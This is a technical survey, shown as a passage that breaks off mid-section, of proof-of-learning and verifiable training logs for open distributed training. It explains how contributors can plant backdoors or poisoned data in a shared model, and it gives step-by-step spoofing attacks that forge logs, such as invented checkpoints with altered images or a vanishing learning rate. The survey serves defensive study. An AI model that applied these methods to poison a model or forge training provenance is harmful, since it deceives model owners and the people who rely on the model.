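# Proof-of-learning and verifiable training logs as provenance for open training runs

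## What a training log records and what it is meant to prove

A training log is the stored record of how a machine learning model was trained. It holds copies of the model saved at intervals, the order of the training data, the settings and, where several parties trained the model together, a note of who contributed what. Developers keep such logs mostly to restart a run after a crash. Since 2021 researchers have also studied them as evidence, beginning with proof-of-learning, a scheme in which a model's owner, called the prover, offers the log as proof of having trained the model, and another party, called the verifier, checks it.

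A finished model consists of numbers called weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which data or code produced them. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) pointed out that a second run of the same code on the same data can give different weights, so an outsider cannot confirm that published code and data produced a model by running the training again. In an open training run, people or machines outside the organizer's control contribute computation, data or updates, so even the organizer does not know first-hand how the model was produced.

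### How training works

Nearly all large models learn by some variant of stochastic gradient descent. The training program draws a small random batch of examples, measures how badly the model does on them (the loss), computes the direction in which each weight would have to move to lower that loss (the gradient), and moves every weight a little way. In the notation of Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, one such step is

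$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \,\nabla_{W_{i-1}} \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$$

where $W_i$ stands for the weights after step $i$, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$ for the average loss over the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch.

In practice, the program that applies the gradient, the optimizer, also uses information from earlier steps. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to scale the next update. These averages are the optimizer state. A run restarted from the weights alone, with the averages set back to zero, takes a different next step from the original run. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and it includes the optimizer state if someone may want to continue or repeat the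 run from there. Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. A pseudorandom generator produces them from a starting number, the seed, so a verifier can regenerate the same sequence if the log includes the seed.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) stress in *SciCheck* that two honest runs from different random starting weights end in different but equally valid models, so a verifier gains nothing by retraining from scratch and comparing the results. However, a few steps run from a saved state with a known sequence of batches come out the same each time, up to small rounding differences between machines. The verifier can therefore check a log by loading one checkpoint, repeating the logged steps (a replay), and measuring how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The largest distance the verifier accepts is the tolerance. Replaying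 the whole log would take about as much computation as the training did, so verifiers usually replay only a chosen part, which is called a spot check.

### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

Replay requires assurance that the prover did not rewrite the log later, and cryptography provides it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A prover can make a commitment to some data by mixing the data with a random number and publishing the hash of the result. The data stay secret because the random number prevents outsiders from guessing them by trial, and the prover cannot later swap in other data without detection.

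For a large dataset, the prover can build a Merkle tree by hashing each document, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single root remains. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes such records for people who sell training data, states that proving one document belongs to a set of $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ hashes. For a million documents, that is about 20. The same paper links the entries of a training log in a hash chain, where each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, so changing any entry breaks every later link.

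If a replay ends with weights even slightly different from the logged ones, the two hashes differ completely, so the verifier needs the weights themselves to measure how far apart they are. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) avoids this problem by making the trainer and auditor round their numbers identically, which lets them compare weights using a Merkle tree.

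The holder of a private key can produce a digital signature for a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not show who signed them or whether the file's content is true.

### An open training run

Ordinary distributed training exchanges gradients after every step, which demands the fast connections of a data center. Open runs mostly use a looser method, known from *DiLoCo* (2023). At the start of round $t$ every contributor holds the same shared weights $\theta_t$. Contributor $k$ trains alone for $H$ steps, ends at local weights $\theta_{t,k}$, and submits the difference. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) writes this update as local weights minus shared weights. In its simplest form the round then ends with an average over all $K$ contributors:

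$$\Delta_{t,k} = \theta_{t,k} - \theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_{t,k}$$

Everyone downloads $\theta_{t+1}$ and the next round begins.

Two complications in real runs matter for anyone who later reads the log. First, DiLoCo passes the average through a second optimizer with momentum, so the change in one round also includes a share of the changes from earlier rounds. Second, contributors keep private state between rounds. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that each worker retains its local optimizer state instead of resetting it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which contributors also compress their updates heavily and carry most of the part they did not send over to the next round. A verifier who has only the shared weights and the data cannot replay such a contributor's work exactly,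 so the log must also include the private state.

### An invented run and one of its log entries

Later calculations use an invented run in which 30 contributors train a model of 10 billion parameters (the individual weights) over 1,000 rounds. Each contributor takes 100 local steps per round, and the organizer averages the updates as in the formula above, without momentum or compression. The run produces 30 × 1,000 = 30,000 signed updates from 3 million local training steps. This size is realistic. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of a model with 10 billion parameters by 30 compute providers, though at most 14 machines took part at once.

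For each update the contributor signs one log entry. The entry of contributor 17 in round 412 might look like this:

| Field | Content (invented) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 412 | Places the entry in the run |
| Key | Public key of contributor 17 | Lets anyone check the signature |
| Hash of starting weights | 9f3c…a1 | Ties the entry to the shared weights of round 412 |
| Batch indices | 100 lists of example numbers, one per local step | Gives the order of the data for a replay |
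| Data hashes | 100 Merkle roots, one per batch | Fixes the content behind the example numbers |
| Settings | Optimizer, learning rates, seed, software version, GPU type, hash of the optimizer state left over from round 411 | Supplies what else a replay needs |
| Hash of the update | 51be…07 | Identifies the file that the contributor submitted |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above | Binds the entry to the key |

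Jia and colleagues explain that a prover with a private dataset has to supply the data hashes at the outset, along with the batch indices, because a cheat who had published only indices could wait for the verifier's request and then construct examples that fit the logged weights. The settings field follows the kind of list that Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* for signed statements about training, which ranges from dataset versions and code commits to driver versions.

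The entry is small because it consists mostly of hashes. A replay needs the data that was hashed (the starting weights, the optimizer state, the 100 batches and the update), so somebody must have kept it. The entry also omits the 99 intermediate states between the starting weights and the end of the round, so a verifier must repeat all 100 steps to check it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that instead writes a signed record for every step. Each record contains short fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step, and the "after" fingerprints in one record must match the "before" fingerprints in the next. The invented run would then have 3 million records instead of 30,000.

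The organizer's part is much easier to check than the contributors'. Anyone with the 30 update files from round 412 can average them, add the average to the shared weights and see whether the hash of the result matches the hash of the starting weights in the entries for round 413. This takes arithmetic but no training, and it works only if everyone adds the numbers in the same order.

### Planted behaviors

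A participant in an open run may use their access to teach the model something the others do not want. A planted behavior is any behavior that a participant deliberately trains into the model. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. Ordinary tests usually miss backdoors because the tester does not know the trigger.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack by the strength of the trigger and the share of poisoned examples in the attacker's batches, and measures its success by how often the model misbehaves when the trigger is present. An attacker who wants to stay hidden keeps both the strength and the share low. The poisoned batches still go through gradient descent with a real loss and optimizer, so a record of the computation may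 show nothing unusual.

### Four claims

People who propose training logs for open runs hope to support claims of quite different kinds with them. For the entry of contributor 17 the claims would be:

- **Work:** the contributor carried out the training that the entry describes.
- **Data:** the contributor trained on the data that the entry names, and on nothing else.
- **Signature:** a certain key signed this update.
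- **Cause:** this update produced a certain behavior in the finished model.

Good evidence for one of these claims still leaves much of the next unproven.

Proof that a contributor did the work doesn't show which data they used, because a contributor who swaps in poisoned examples does as much computation as an honest one. Nguyen and colleagues treat training on forbidden data and submitting a fabricated result as separate attacks, since only the fabricator skips the training. Some checks cover both work and data, but only coarsely. The validator that Lidin and colleagues describe scores an update mainly by whether it lowers the loss on small samples of text, and gives a negative score if the update helps more on random text than on the text assigned to that contributor. That catches a contributor who ignored the assignment, but an update from mostly assigned batches with a few poisoned examples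 mixed in could well pass.

A successful replay is better evidence because it uses the named data. But it shows only that training on those data from the logged start ends within the tolerance of the logged end, and other data might lead there too. Showing that the run trained on the named data "and on nothing else" also takes much more than a match on one entry. Liu and Sharma treat whether a run used a given example and whether it did not as separate questions. One entry can show that the run used the example, but showing that it did not depends on every entry in the log, on the log being complete, and on the history of the weights the run started from.

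Evidence about data does not identify anyone. A stolen log still replays correctly, so Jia and colleagues require the prover to encrypt and sign the log, and recommend a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have published it first. A signature does not make up for weak evidence on the other points, because a contributor can sign a false list of batches as easily as a true one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* states that its hash-chained ledger establishes only the integrity of the record, not that anyone computed the training correctly. A signature also identifies only a key, not the person using it. One person may hold ten of the 30 keys, or someone may have stolen contributor 17's key.

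The largest inference is from signature to cause. The organizer averaged the update from round 412 with 29 others, and 588 more rounds followed. The update caused a backdoor if the backdoor would be missing, or weaker, had the organizer left the update out. A proper test would rerun the rest of the training without the update. Subtracting it from the final weights is not enough, because all 17,640 later updates started from weights that already contained it. The behavior may also come from many updates, none of which would have sufficed alone. In the model of Seddik and colleagues, where trainers take turns instead of averaging, an attacker needs a certain number of malicious steps to install a backdoor, and enough honest steps afterwards remove it, so a malicious update can also have no effect on the final model's behavior.

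Proposals for verifiable training sometimes conflate proving how a model was trained with proving that the training introduced no backdoors. Aguirre and Millet built a prototype that uses a security chip to bind a model's weights to the code and data of its fine-tuning. They write that this lets a verifier attest that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list detecting poisoned models or datasets among the problems the project does not address. The second statement is more accurate, and Tan and colleagues agree that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor. If someone had poisoned a public dataset before the invented run began, contributor 17 could train on it exactly as instructed, sign the result truthfully and pass every replay, and the log would contain no record of the person who poisoned it.

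## The original proof-of-learning scheme of 2021

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning so that a valid log should show that the prover did the computation needed to train a model and computed the training steps correctly. The scheme adds only record keeping and does not change the model or the training method.

### Two uses for the log

The first use is settling who owns a model. Suppose a company trains a model and someone steals the weights. Both now hold the same file and say they trained it. The company can give its log to a court or another arbitrator, but the thief has no record of how training produced the weights. In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) compare the trainer, who owns the model because they spent computation on it, to a car buyer, who owns the car because they spent money on it.

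The log protects only those exact weights. A thief can also query a model and train a copy on its answers. Jia and colleagues concede that the log cannot prevent this or connect the copy to the original.

The other use is closer to an open training run. A model owner sends batches of data to outside workers, who train for some steps and return new weights. The worker is the prover and the model owner is the verifier. A worker may return wrong weights because its hardware failed or because somebody wants to sabotage the run. The owner needs some way to detect such workers, known in computer science as "Byzantine" participants, meaning ones that may behave arbitrarily.

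The name "proof-of-learning" recalls proof-of-work, the method by which Bitcoin and similar systems require participants to perform computation. But a proof-of-work puzzle takes a lot of computation to solve and very little to check, whereas replaying a training step takes about as much computation as the original step.

### What the adversary knows

Jia and colleagues assume that the adversary has the final weights, the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer and its settings. The adversary also has the whole training dataset and may modify it, but lacks the original run's sources of randomness: the starting weights, the batch order, the seeds and the hardware noise. They also assume that the verifier is honest.

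The scheme's two requirements concern expected cost. Write $C_{\mathcal{T}}$ for the cost of honest training, $C_{\mathcal{V}}$ for the cost of verification and $C_{\mathcal{A}}$ for the cost of any other way of producing a log that passes. Then the scheme should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\mathcal{V}}] \le \mathbb{E}[C_{\mathcal{T}}] \le \mathbb{E}[C_{\mathcal{A}}].$$

The scheme does not try to stop a thief who does as much computation as the original training required, because that thief gains nothing from the theft. It fails if someone can produce a passing log with less computation. Jia and colleagues consider several ways an adversary might try to do this. The adversary might reconstruct the owner's log exactly, find a different valid log that ends at the same weights, or fabricate an invalid log that still passes. They might also alter the stolen model slightly, without hurting its performance,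 and produce a valid log for the altered version.

### Making the log

The proof is a tuple of four parts, $(\mathbb{W}, \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$, each ordered by training step:

- $\mathbb{W}$ holds the model's weights, saved at intervals.
- $\mathbb{I}$ holds the indices of the examples in each batch.
- $\mathbb{H}$ holds a short signature of the data in each batch, which does the job of the data hashes in the entry of contributor 17.
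- $\mathbb{A}$ holds auxiliary information, such as the learning rate, the architecture, the optimizer and the loss function.

The prover draws random initial weights and records which named method it used. At the start of each epoch, the training program shuffles the dataset and splits it into $S$ batches. At every step it updates the weights and logs the batch's indices and data signature, along with the current settings. At every $k$-th step it also saves the weights to the log as a checkpoint. After $E$ epochs the run has taken $E \cdot S$ steps and the log contains about $E \cdot S / k$ checkpoints, which take up most of the storage. The prover then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it.

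### Checking the log

Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on two image classifiers of a common type called residual networks. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has as many images in 100 classes. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. Verification of such a log goes as follows:

1. The verifier checks the prover's signature and decrypts the log.
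2. The verifier tests whether the first weights in the log really look random.
3. For every pair of neighboring checkpoints, the verifier computes how far the weights moved, then ranks these moves by size within each epoch.
4. For the $Q$ largest moves in each epoch, the verifier obtains the data, checks it against the signatures in the log, loads the earlier checkpoint and replays $k$ steps.
5. The verifier measures the distance between the replayed weights $W'_{t+k}$ and the logged weights $W_{t+k}$. If it exceeds the tolerance $\delta$ even once, the verifier rejects the log.

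The verifier checks the starting weights to prevent a thief from beginning the log with the stolen model and claiming that its weights were drawn at random. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how well a set of numbers fits a stated probability distribution. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a fit at least this poor if the numbers did come from that distribution. The verifier tests each layer separately and rejects the log if any layer's p-value is too low. The prover must choose the distribution from a public list, since otherwise a thief could invent one to suit the stolen weights.

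With a cutoff of 0.01, ResNet-20 failed this test after 7 training steps on average and ResNet-50 after a single step. Both models still classified images barely better than chance at that point, so a thief could not pass off even a slightly trained model as newly initialized.

The verifier replays the largest moves because honest training tends to move the weights a little at a time, since large steps overshoot, while a fabricated log usually has to cover a long distance somewhere. Jia and colleagues tested this by joining two honest logs. They trained a fresh model from random weights for some number of steps, then jumped to the "stolen" model and fine-tuned it for one epoch. The joined log begins with random weights, ends with a good model and contains only one false step. A verifier who replayed 200 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding that step. Replaying the largest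 step in each epoch instead would take the same amount of work and find it every time, because the jump was far larger than any honest step.

Checking only the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch works only if the adversary doesn't plan for it. Jia and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows $Q$ could take $Q$ genuine steps per epoch with a huge learning rate, and the verifier would then check only those. They suggest using a larger $Q$, checking some additional steps at random, or checking the model's accuracy during training, which such steps would probably reduce. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later carried out an attack of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

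The verifier replays $E \cdot Q \cdot k$ of the $E \cdot S$ training steps, a fraction of $Qk/S$. With $Q = 1$ and a checkpoint at every step, that is 200 steps out of 78,000, but the prover has to save 78,000 checkpoints. Saving every 12 steps cuts this to 6,500 checkpoints but raises the fraction replayed to about 3%. Jia and colleagues note that many developers already save a checkpoint once per epoch, so a log made from those needs no extra storage. However, each epoch then contains only one interval, so the verifier has to replay the entire run.

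Verification also exposes training data. If the prover keeps the dataset private until the verifier asks for particular batches, the verifier can expect to see a share of the examples equal to

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}.$$

If the verifier replays one step in each of 200 epochs, it sees about 40% of the dataset. If it replays one 12-step interval in each epoch, it sees 99.8%. Jia and colleagues suggest that the two parties could use multi-party computation, a cryptographic way of computing on data without revealing it, but verification would then require more compute.

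### Models that start from earlier weights

Developers often start from a model that already works, rather than from random weights, and continue training it on new data. A thief can easily exploit this practice by training a stolen model for a few more steps, logging those steps truthfully and claiming the resulting model.

The scheme therefore requires a chain of trust. A prover who starts from existing weights must also supply a valid log for those weights. If that log starts from existing weights too, those earlier weights need their own log, and so on back to a random initialization. The verifier keeps a record of logs that have already passed, so it can usually check an earlier log by looking it up. If a prover starts from a public model released without a log, the verifier rejects the result even if the later training was honest.

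Long chains have a statistical problem as well. Even an honest log has some chance of failing, and the probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr[\text{the whole chain passes}] = \prod_{j} \Pr[\text{log } j \text{ passes}].$$

Jia and colleagues name this as a limitation but had no chains to measure it on. An open training run is close to the worst case, because every update starts from shared weights that all the earlier updates helped to produce. Suppose that each honest entry in the invented run of 30 contributors has a 99.99% chance of passing, independently of the others. If the verifier replayed all 30,000 entries, an honest run would pass without a failure only about 5% of the time. The organizer would therefore need a procedure for honest entries that fail.

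### Why a replay is inexact

Computers store weights with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of small processors, and it can combine their results in a different order on different GPU models, or even in two runs on the same GPU.

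Jia and colleagues represent all such effects by adding a noise term $z_t$ to the training step:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \,\nabla_{W_t}\hat{\mathcal{L}}_t + z_t$$

The noise in one step is tiny, but the next step computes its gradient from slightly different weights and adds new noise. These differences accumulate, and after thousands of steps the replay has diverged from the original run.

To judge the size of the error, Jia and colleagues divided it by a reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$, the average distance between two models of the same design that started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. Measured as ordinary straight-line distance between the weights, it was 71.4 for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for ResNet-50. Fang and colleagues, a group that includes all seven authors of the 2021 paper, later measured nearly the same values. A normalized error of 1 means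 that the replay ended as far from the original as an unrelated model would. The results, again in straight-line distance, were:

| Replay | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from its own checkpoint | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Whole run from the start | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Whole run from the start, deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

The replays of the whole run used the same starting weights, the same batches in the same order and the same settings as the original, but the replayed ResNet-20 still ended almost as far from the original as a separately trained model. A verifier who compared only the final weights could hardly tell an honest prover from someone who had trained another model. Restarting from each logged checkpoint solves this problem because it removes the error accumulated up to that point.

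The deterministic operations in the last row are a setting in the training software that avoids some sources of randomness. They reduced the error for ResNet-20 by about 40%, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They made no difference for ResNet-50, probably because its noise came mainly from operations that the setting does not cover. For CIFAR-10, replaying one epoch at a time from ordinary checkpoints gave a smaller error than the deterministic setting over the whole run, without slowing training or lowering accuracy. The learning rate hardly affected the error until the rate reached 1, where training itself becomes unstable.

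Jia and colleagues hoped that better random number generators might remove most of the noise. Such generators would make the random draws repeatable but not fix the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Later systems dealt with the arithmetic. *Verde*, from Gensyn, a company that runs a market for computing power, includes a software library meant to give bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware.

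### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between unrelated models:

$$\max_t \varepsilon(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\varepsilon(t)$ is the error of the replay that starts at step $t$. For single steps the room between these limits is wide, a factor of 1,000 for ResNet-20. It shrinks as the interval $k$ grows, since a longer replay builds up more error. The verifier must set $\delta$ beforehand for the particular model, dataset, hardware and interval. Jia and colleagues put it about two orders of magnitude below the reference distance. For ResNet-20 that is roughly 0.7, or ten times the error of replaying a single step.

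The 2021 paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, setting the tolerance to the average size of a few training updates. This seems much too generous for checking single steps, because if the tolerance is as large as an ordinary update, a verifier cannot reliably tell whether the prover took a step or skipped it. Later attacks exploited this kind of slack.

Fang and colleagues point out that a tight tolerance rejects some honest logs and a loose one accepts some false ones, so the best value depends on how the noise behaves. The original scheme justifies a single fixed tolerance by assuming that the noise is independent and identically distributed across steps, which they call an oversimplification. They prove that, for any desired rate of accepting honest steps, each step has a smallest sufficient tolerance, but nobody has a noise model accurate enough to calculate it.

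### Why faking a log should cost more than training

The security argument assumes that training is easy to run forward but hard to run backward. A thief who has the final weights must still construct a plausible sequence of training steps that leads to them from a random initialization.

Jia and colleagues use a theorem about entropy to rule out one approach, reproducing the owner's route exactly. Entropy measures the information needed to identify which possible outcome occurred. Each training step depends only on the current state and adds fresh noise, so each step adds the same amount of entropy, $H(z_0)$. The route's total entropy therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially. If the noise contributed only one bit per step, a run of 78,000 steps would have $2^{78{,}000}$ equally likely routes.

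The proof relies on the assumption about noise that Fang and colleagues criticize. For an optimizer such as AdamW, it also requires the "current state" to include the running averages. Entropy counts possible routes but doesn't measure the distance between them. The theorem therefore explains why nobody can expect a replay to follow the same route, but the evidence that replays end far from the original comes from the measurements.

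The thief does not need the owner's route, though, since any valid route to the stolen weights will do. One way to build it is to start at the end and undo one step at a time. Given $W_t$, the thief must find earlier weights $W_{t-1}$ that satisfy

$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta\,\nabla_{W_{t-1}}\mathcal{L} = 0.$$

The unknown weights $W_{t-1}$ also appear inside the gradient, and for a deep network nobody knows a formula that solves this equation. A numerical solver has to start with a guess for $W_{t-1}$, compute the gradient there and improve the guess. Confirming even a perfect first guess takes one gradient computation, which is about as much computation as a training step. Undoing a step should therefore take at least as much computation as taking it. Jia and colleagues say they know of no way to prove this formally, and they state it as a conjecture about numerical root-finding methods.

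The thief might still save work by taking fewer, larger steps backward. To test this, Jia and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, for 5 epochs and undid 50 steps at various learning rates. Above a learning rate of 0.0001, the error grew quickly within a few steps, so the resulting log was invalid. Every rate they tested required at least ten times as many gradient computations as training.

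They also undid 50 steps on the larger networks. Replaying the recovered steps gave normalized errors of 0.048 for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest logs. A tolerance of one hundredth of the reference distance would reject both recovered routes, though the ResNet-50 route only by a fairly small margin. The weights at the beginning of the recovered routes also failed the randomness test.

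Finally, the thief can train forward from a random start while steering toward the stolen weights, for example by adding a loss term that penalizes distance from them. The verifier would see this term, because the log has to include the loss function, and would ask how the prover knew the final weights before training reached them. Jia and colleagues argue that the thief cannot hide the steering in the training examples either. The penalty does not depend on the examples, so the thief cannot use its gradient to work out how to change them. Searching for suitable examples without a gradient took far more computation than training.

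The parts of this argument have quite different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The entropy of training grows in proportion to the number of steps | Proved, if the noise is independent and identically distributed |
| The backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one | Proved; that it has strictly more is a hypothesis |
| Undoing training costs at least as much as training | Conjectured for numerical root-finding, with experiments on small networks |
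| Joining two honest logs leaves a jump that the verifier will find | Observed for two networks |
| No other method makes a passing log more cheaply | Neither proved nor tested |

The last row matters most in practice. The conjecture is about finding a valid route, in which each step leads to the next, but a log can pass with only a random-looking start and replays that stay within the tolerance at the steps the verifier checks. Jia and colleagues require that such invalid logs also take more work to produce than training does, but their only evidence is that the particular attacks they thought of fail. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the original work had no formal security analysis of the verification, and they consider it an open problem whether knowing the final weights reduces the work of producing a valid log.

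### What the scheme offered for untrusted workers

Jia and colleagues promised that a model owner could trust weights returned by outside workers after checking the accompanying log. A worker who sent back random numbers or had faulty hardware would fail the check. They describe this as a defense against denial of service, meaning attempts to stop the run from making progress. They did not test this defense directly, since they trained only single small classifiers and used no group of workers. One of these classifiers, ResNet-20, has about 270,000 weights, compared with 10 billion in the invented run's model.

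Some parts of the check become easier in this case. The organizer handed out the starting weights, so there is no random initialization to test and no earlier log to request from the contributor. The organizer can also dictate the learning rate and other hyperparameters.

The computation needed for replay depends on how many intermediate checkpoints contributors save. If each contributor in the invented run saved the weights every 10 steps, a round of 100 steps would have ten intervals. Replaying only the interval with the largest weight change for each of the 30 contributors would take as much computation as three contributors use in a round. Contributor 17's entry has no intermediate weights, so a verifier would have to replay the whole round.

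The security argument applies less well to a lazy worker. It concerns a thief who must reach one particular set of final weights, and much of the difficulty comes from having to end exactly there. A lazy worker can submit any weights that pass, so the only real obstacles are the tolerance and the choice of steps to replay.

The scheme is not designed to detect harmful training. Its threat model covers an adversary who modifies data to fake a log, and the data signatures ensure only that the verifier sees the examples the prover committed to. An organizer who assigns the data can check the signatures against its own copy and detect any substitution in the batches it checks. But a contributor who is allowed to use private data can commit to poisoned batches from the start, and the replay will still succeed.

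The 2021 scheme counts such training as honest work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* starts from the broader problem that clients of a commercial training service must trust it not to introduce an attack while training their model.

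## Spoofing attacks on proof-of-learning, 2021 to 2025

A spoof is a log that passes the check although the training it describes did not take place. Jia and colleagues had shown only that their own attempts to make one with less computation than training requires had failed. Within six months another group succeeded, and in 2022 Fang and colleagues published two attacks that need hardly any computation.

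### Invented checkpoints and altered data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, adapted a technique for fooling image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker finds the changes by running gradient descent on the pixels while keeping the weights fixed. Zhang and colleagues altered training images in this way so that a training step on them would produce the result a thief needs.

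Zhang and colleagues first tried altering a single batch, a version they call a strawman. The thief trains honestly from a random start for a while, then alters one last batch to try to make the next step land on the stolen weights. The attack failed. On CIFAR-10, the spoof's error was 0.28 of the reference distance between unrelated models, compared with 0.033 for an honest log that took about as long to make.

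Their working attack invents the checkpoints first and looks for the data afterwards:

1. The thief draws random starting weights from a permitted distribution and rearranges them to resemble the stolen model, putting the largest random value where the stolen model has its largest weight, and so on down. If the stolen weights are (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the random draws are (−0.3, 0.4, 0.0), the start becomes (0.4, −0.3, 0.0). The verifier's test for random starting weights depends only on the set of values, not on their positions, so this start passes.
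2. The thief places checkpoints between the start and the stolen weights, each closer to the last than the tolerance.
3. For each interval the thief takes real images and alters them until their gradient almost vanishes. A replay on these images hardly moves the weights. It ends near the checkpoint where it began, which is within the tolerance of the next one, so the verifier accepts the interval.

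On CIFAR-10, the alterations to the images cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. People could not see the alterations.

Zhang and colleagues count three gradient computations for each round of alterations and find ten rounds enough. With the update itself, a spoofed step therefore takes 31 gradient computations, compared with one for an honest step, so the attacker saves work only by logging a much shorter run. Honest training took 78,000 steps, so by this count a spoof takes less computation only if it has fewer than about 2,516 steps. In timed experiments, the spoof passed verification and took less time than training when it had between 1,000 and 4,000 steps on CIFAR-10, or between 1,300 and 1,700 on CIFAR-100. Altering all the batches of an interval together raised the upper limits to 6,000 and 4,000, respectively.

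Several obvious defenses did not help. The thief could make the fake checkpoints improve in accuracy at the usual pace, so testing their accuracy would not expose the spoof. A verifier could also notice that one claimant's dataset was a slightly altered copy of the other's. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in two, trained the honest model on one part and built the spoof from the other, and the spoof still passed verification.

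The attack fails if the verifier already knows the dataset, because the altered images would not match it. Zhang and colleagues consider it realistic that the verifier would not know it. In their example, two hospitals share patient data, one trains a model, and the other claims the model as its own. The court has never seen the data.

### The objection to the altered-data attack

Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce both versions, and the one-batch attack never converged. They explain that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 whole numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000 continuous ones, so altering the image can produce only a tiny fraction of possible updates. The failure to converge is better evidence against the attack than this explanation, because a batch of 128 images contains 393,216 numbers, more than the model has weights.

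The working attack converged only under a generous tolerance. Training software adds small constants to some calculations for numerical stability, so the gradient never reaches zero, however much the thief alters the images. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had left 100 steps between checkpoints and set the tolerance at a tenth of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues made both numbers ten times smaller, the attack stopped converging. They argue that the verifier chooses the checkpoint interval, so it can easily block an attack that works only at an interval the thief picked.

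The objection is right about the defense but slightly too critical of the attack. An interval of 100 steps was not unusually long, since Jia and colleagues had suggested that one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps, could be enough. A verifier can block the attack by requiring a checkpoint every 10 steps, but the honest prover then has to store ten times as many checkpoints.

### A vanishing learning rate

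Fang and colleagues noticed that the altered images serve only to make the replayed update tiny, which the thief can also do by logging a tiny learning rate. In their "infinitesimal update attack", the thief places closely spaced checkpoints along a straight line from a random start to the stolen weights, and logs a learning rate so small that no gradient could move the weights noticeably. The rest of the log, including the data, can be random.

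They measure costs in forward passes, a forward pass being one run of a batch through the model. Computing the gradient takes about two more, so an honest training step costs three. The new attack only has to add up weights, which costs at most about one forward pass per interval. For the altered-data attack they calculate at least

$$(43n + 1)\,k$$

forward passes per interval, where $n$ is the number of rounds of alterations and $k$ the number of steps in the interval. With $n = 10$ and $k = 100$ that is 43,100, while honest training of the same interval takes 300.

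These figures conflict with the earlier paper. At 43,100 forward passes per interval, a spoof of more than about 540 steps would take more computation than the entire honest run, yet Zhang and colleagues timed spoofs of up to 4,000 steps that were faster than honest training. The difference comes partly from the second derivatives that the alterations require. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and found that these took more than 20 times as long as an ordinary gradient, whereas the earlier count had allowed three gradient computations for a whole round. The new attack takes far less computation on either estimate.

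Suppose that the random start is 70 units from a stolen ResNet-20 and that the log has a checkpoint every 12 steps, or 6,500 intervals. Each interval on the straight line is 70 / 6,500, or about 0.011 units long. The logged learning rate lets the replay move only 0.0001 units, so the replay ends about 0.011 units from the next logged checkpoint, well within Jia and colleagues' recommended tolerance of about 0.7 for this model. The verifier could not fix this by lowering the tolerance, because replaying even one honest step produces an error of about 0.07. Any fixed tolerance that accepts honest training also accepts this spoof, even if the verifier replays every interval. The verifier did so in Fang and colleagues' experiments, and the spoof passed on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

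The remedy is to compare the error with the size of the update. Write $g$ for the logged update, from one checkpoint to the next, and $g'$ for the update that the replay produces. The verifier accepts only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \cdot \min\left(\lVert g \rVert,\ \lVert g' \rVert\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The following table applies the rule with $\alpha = 1$ to the spoof and to two invented honest intervals:

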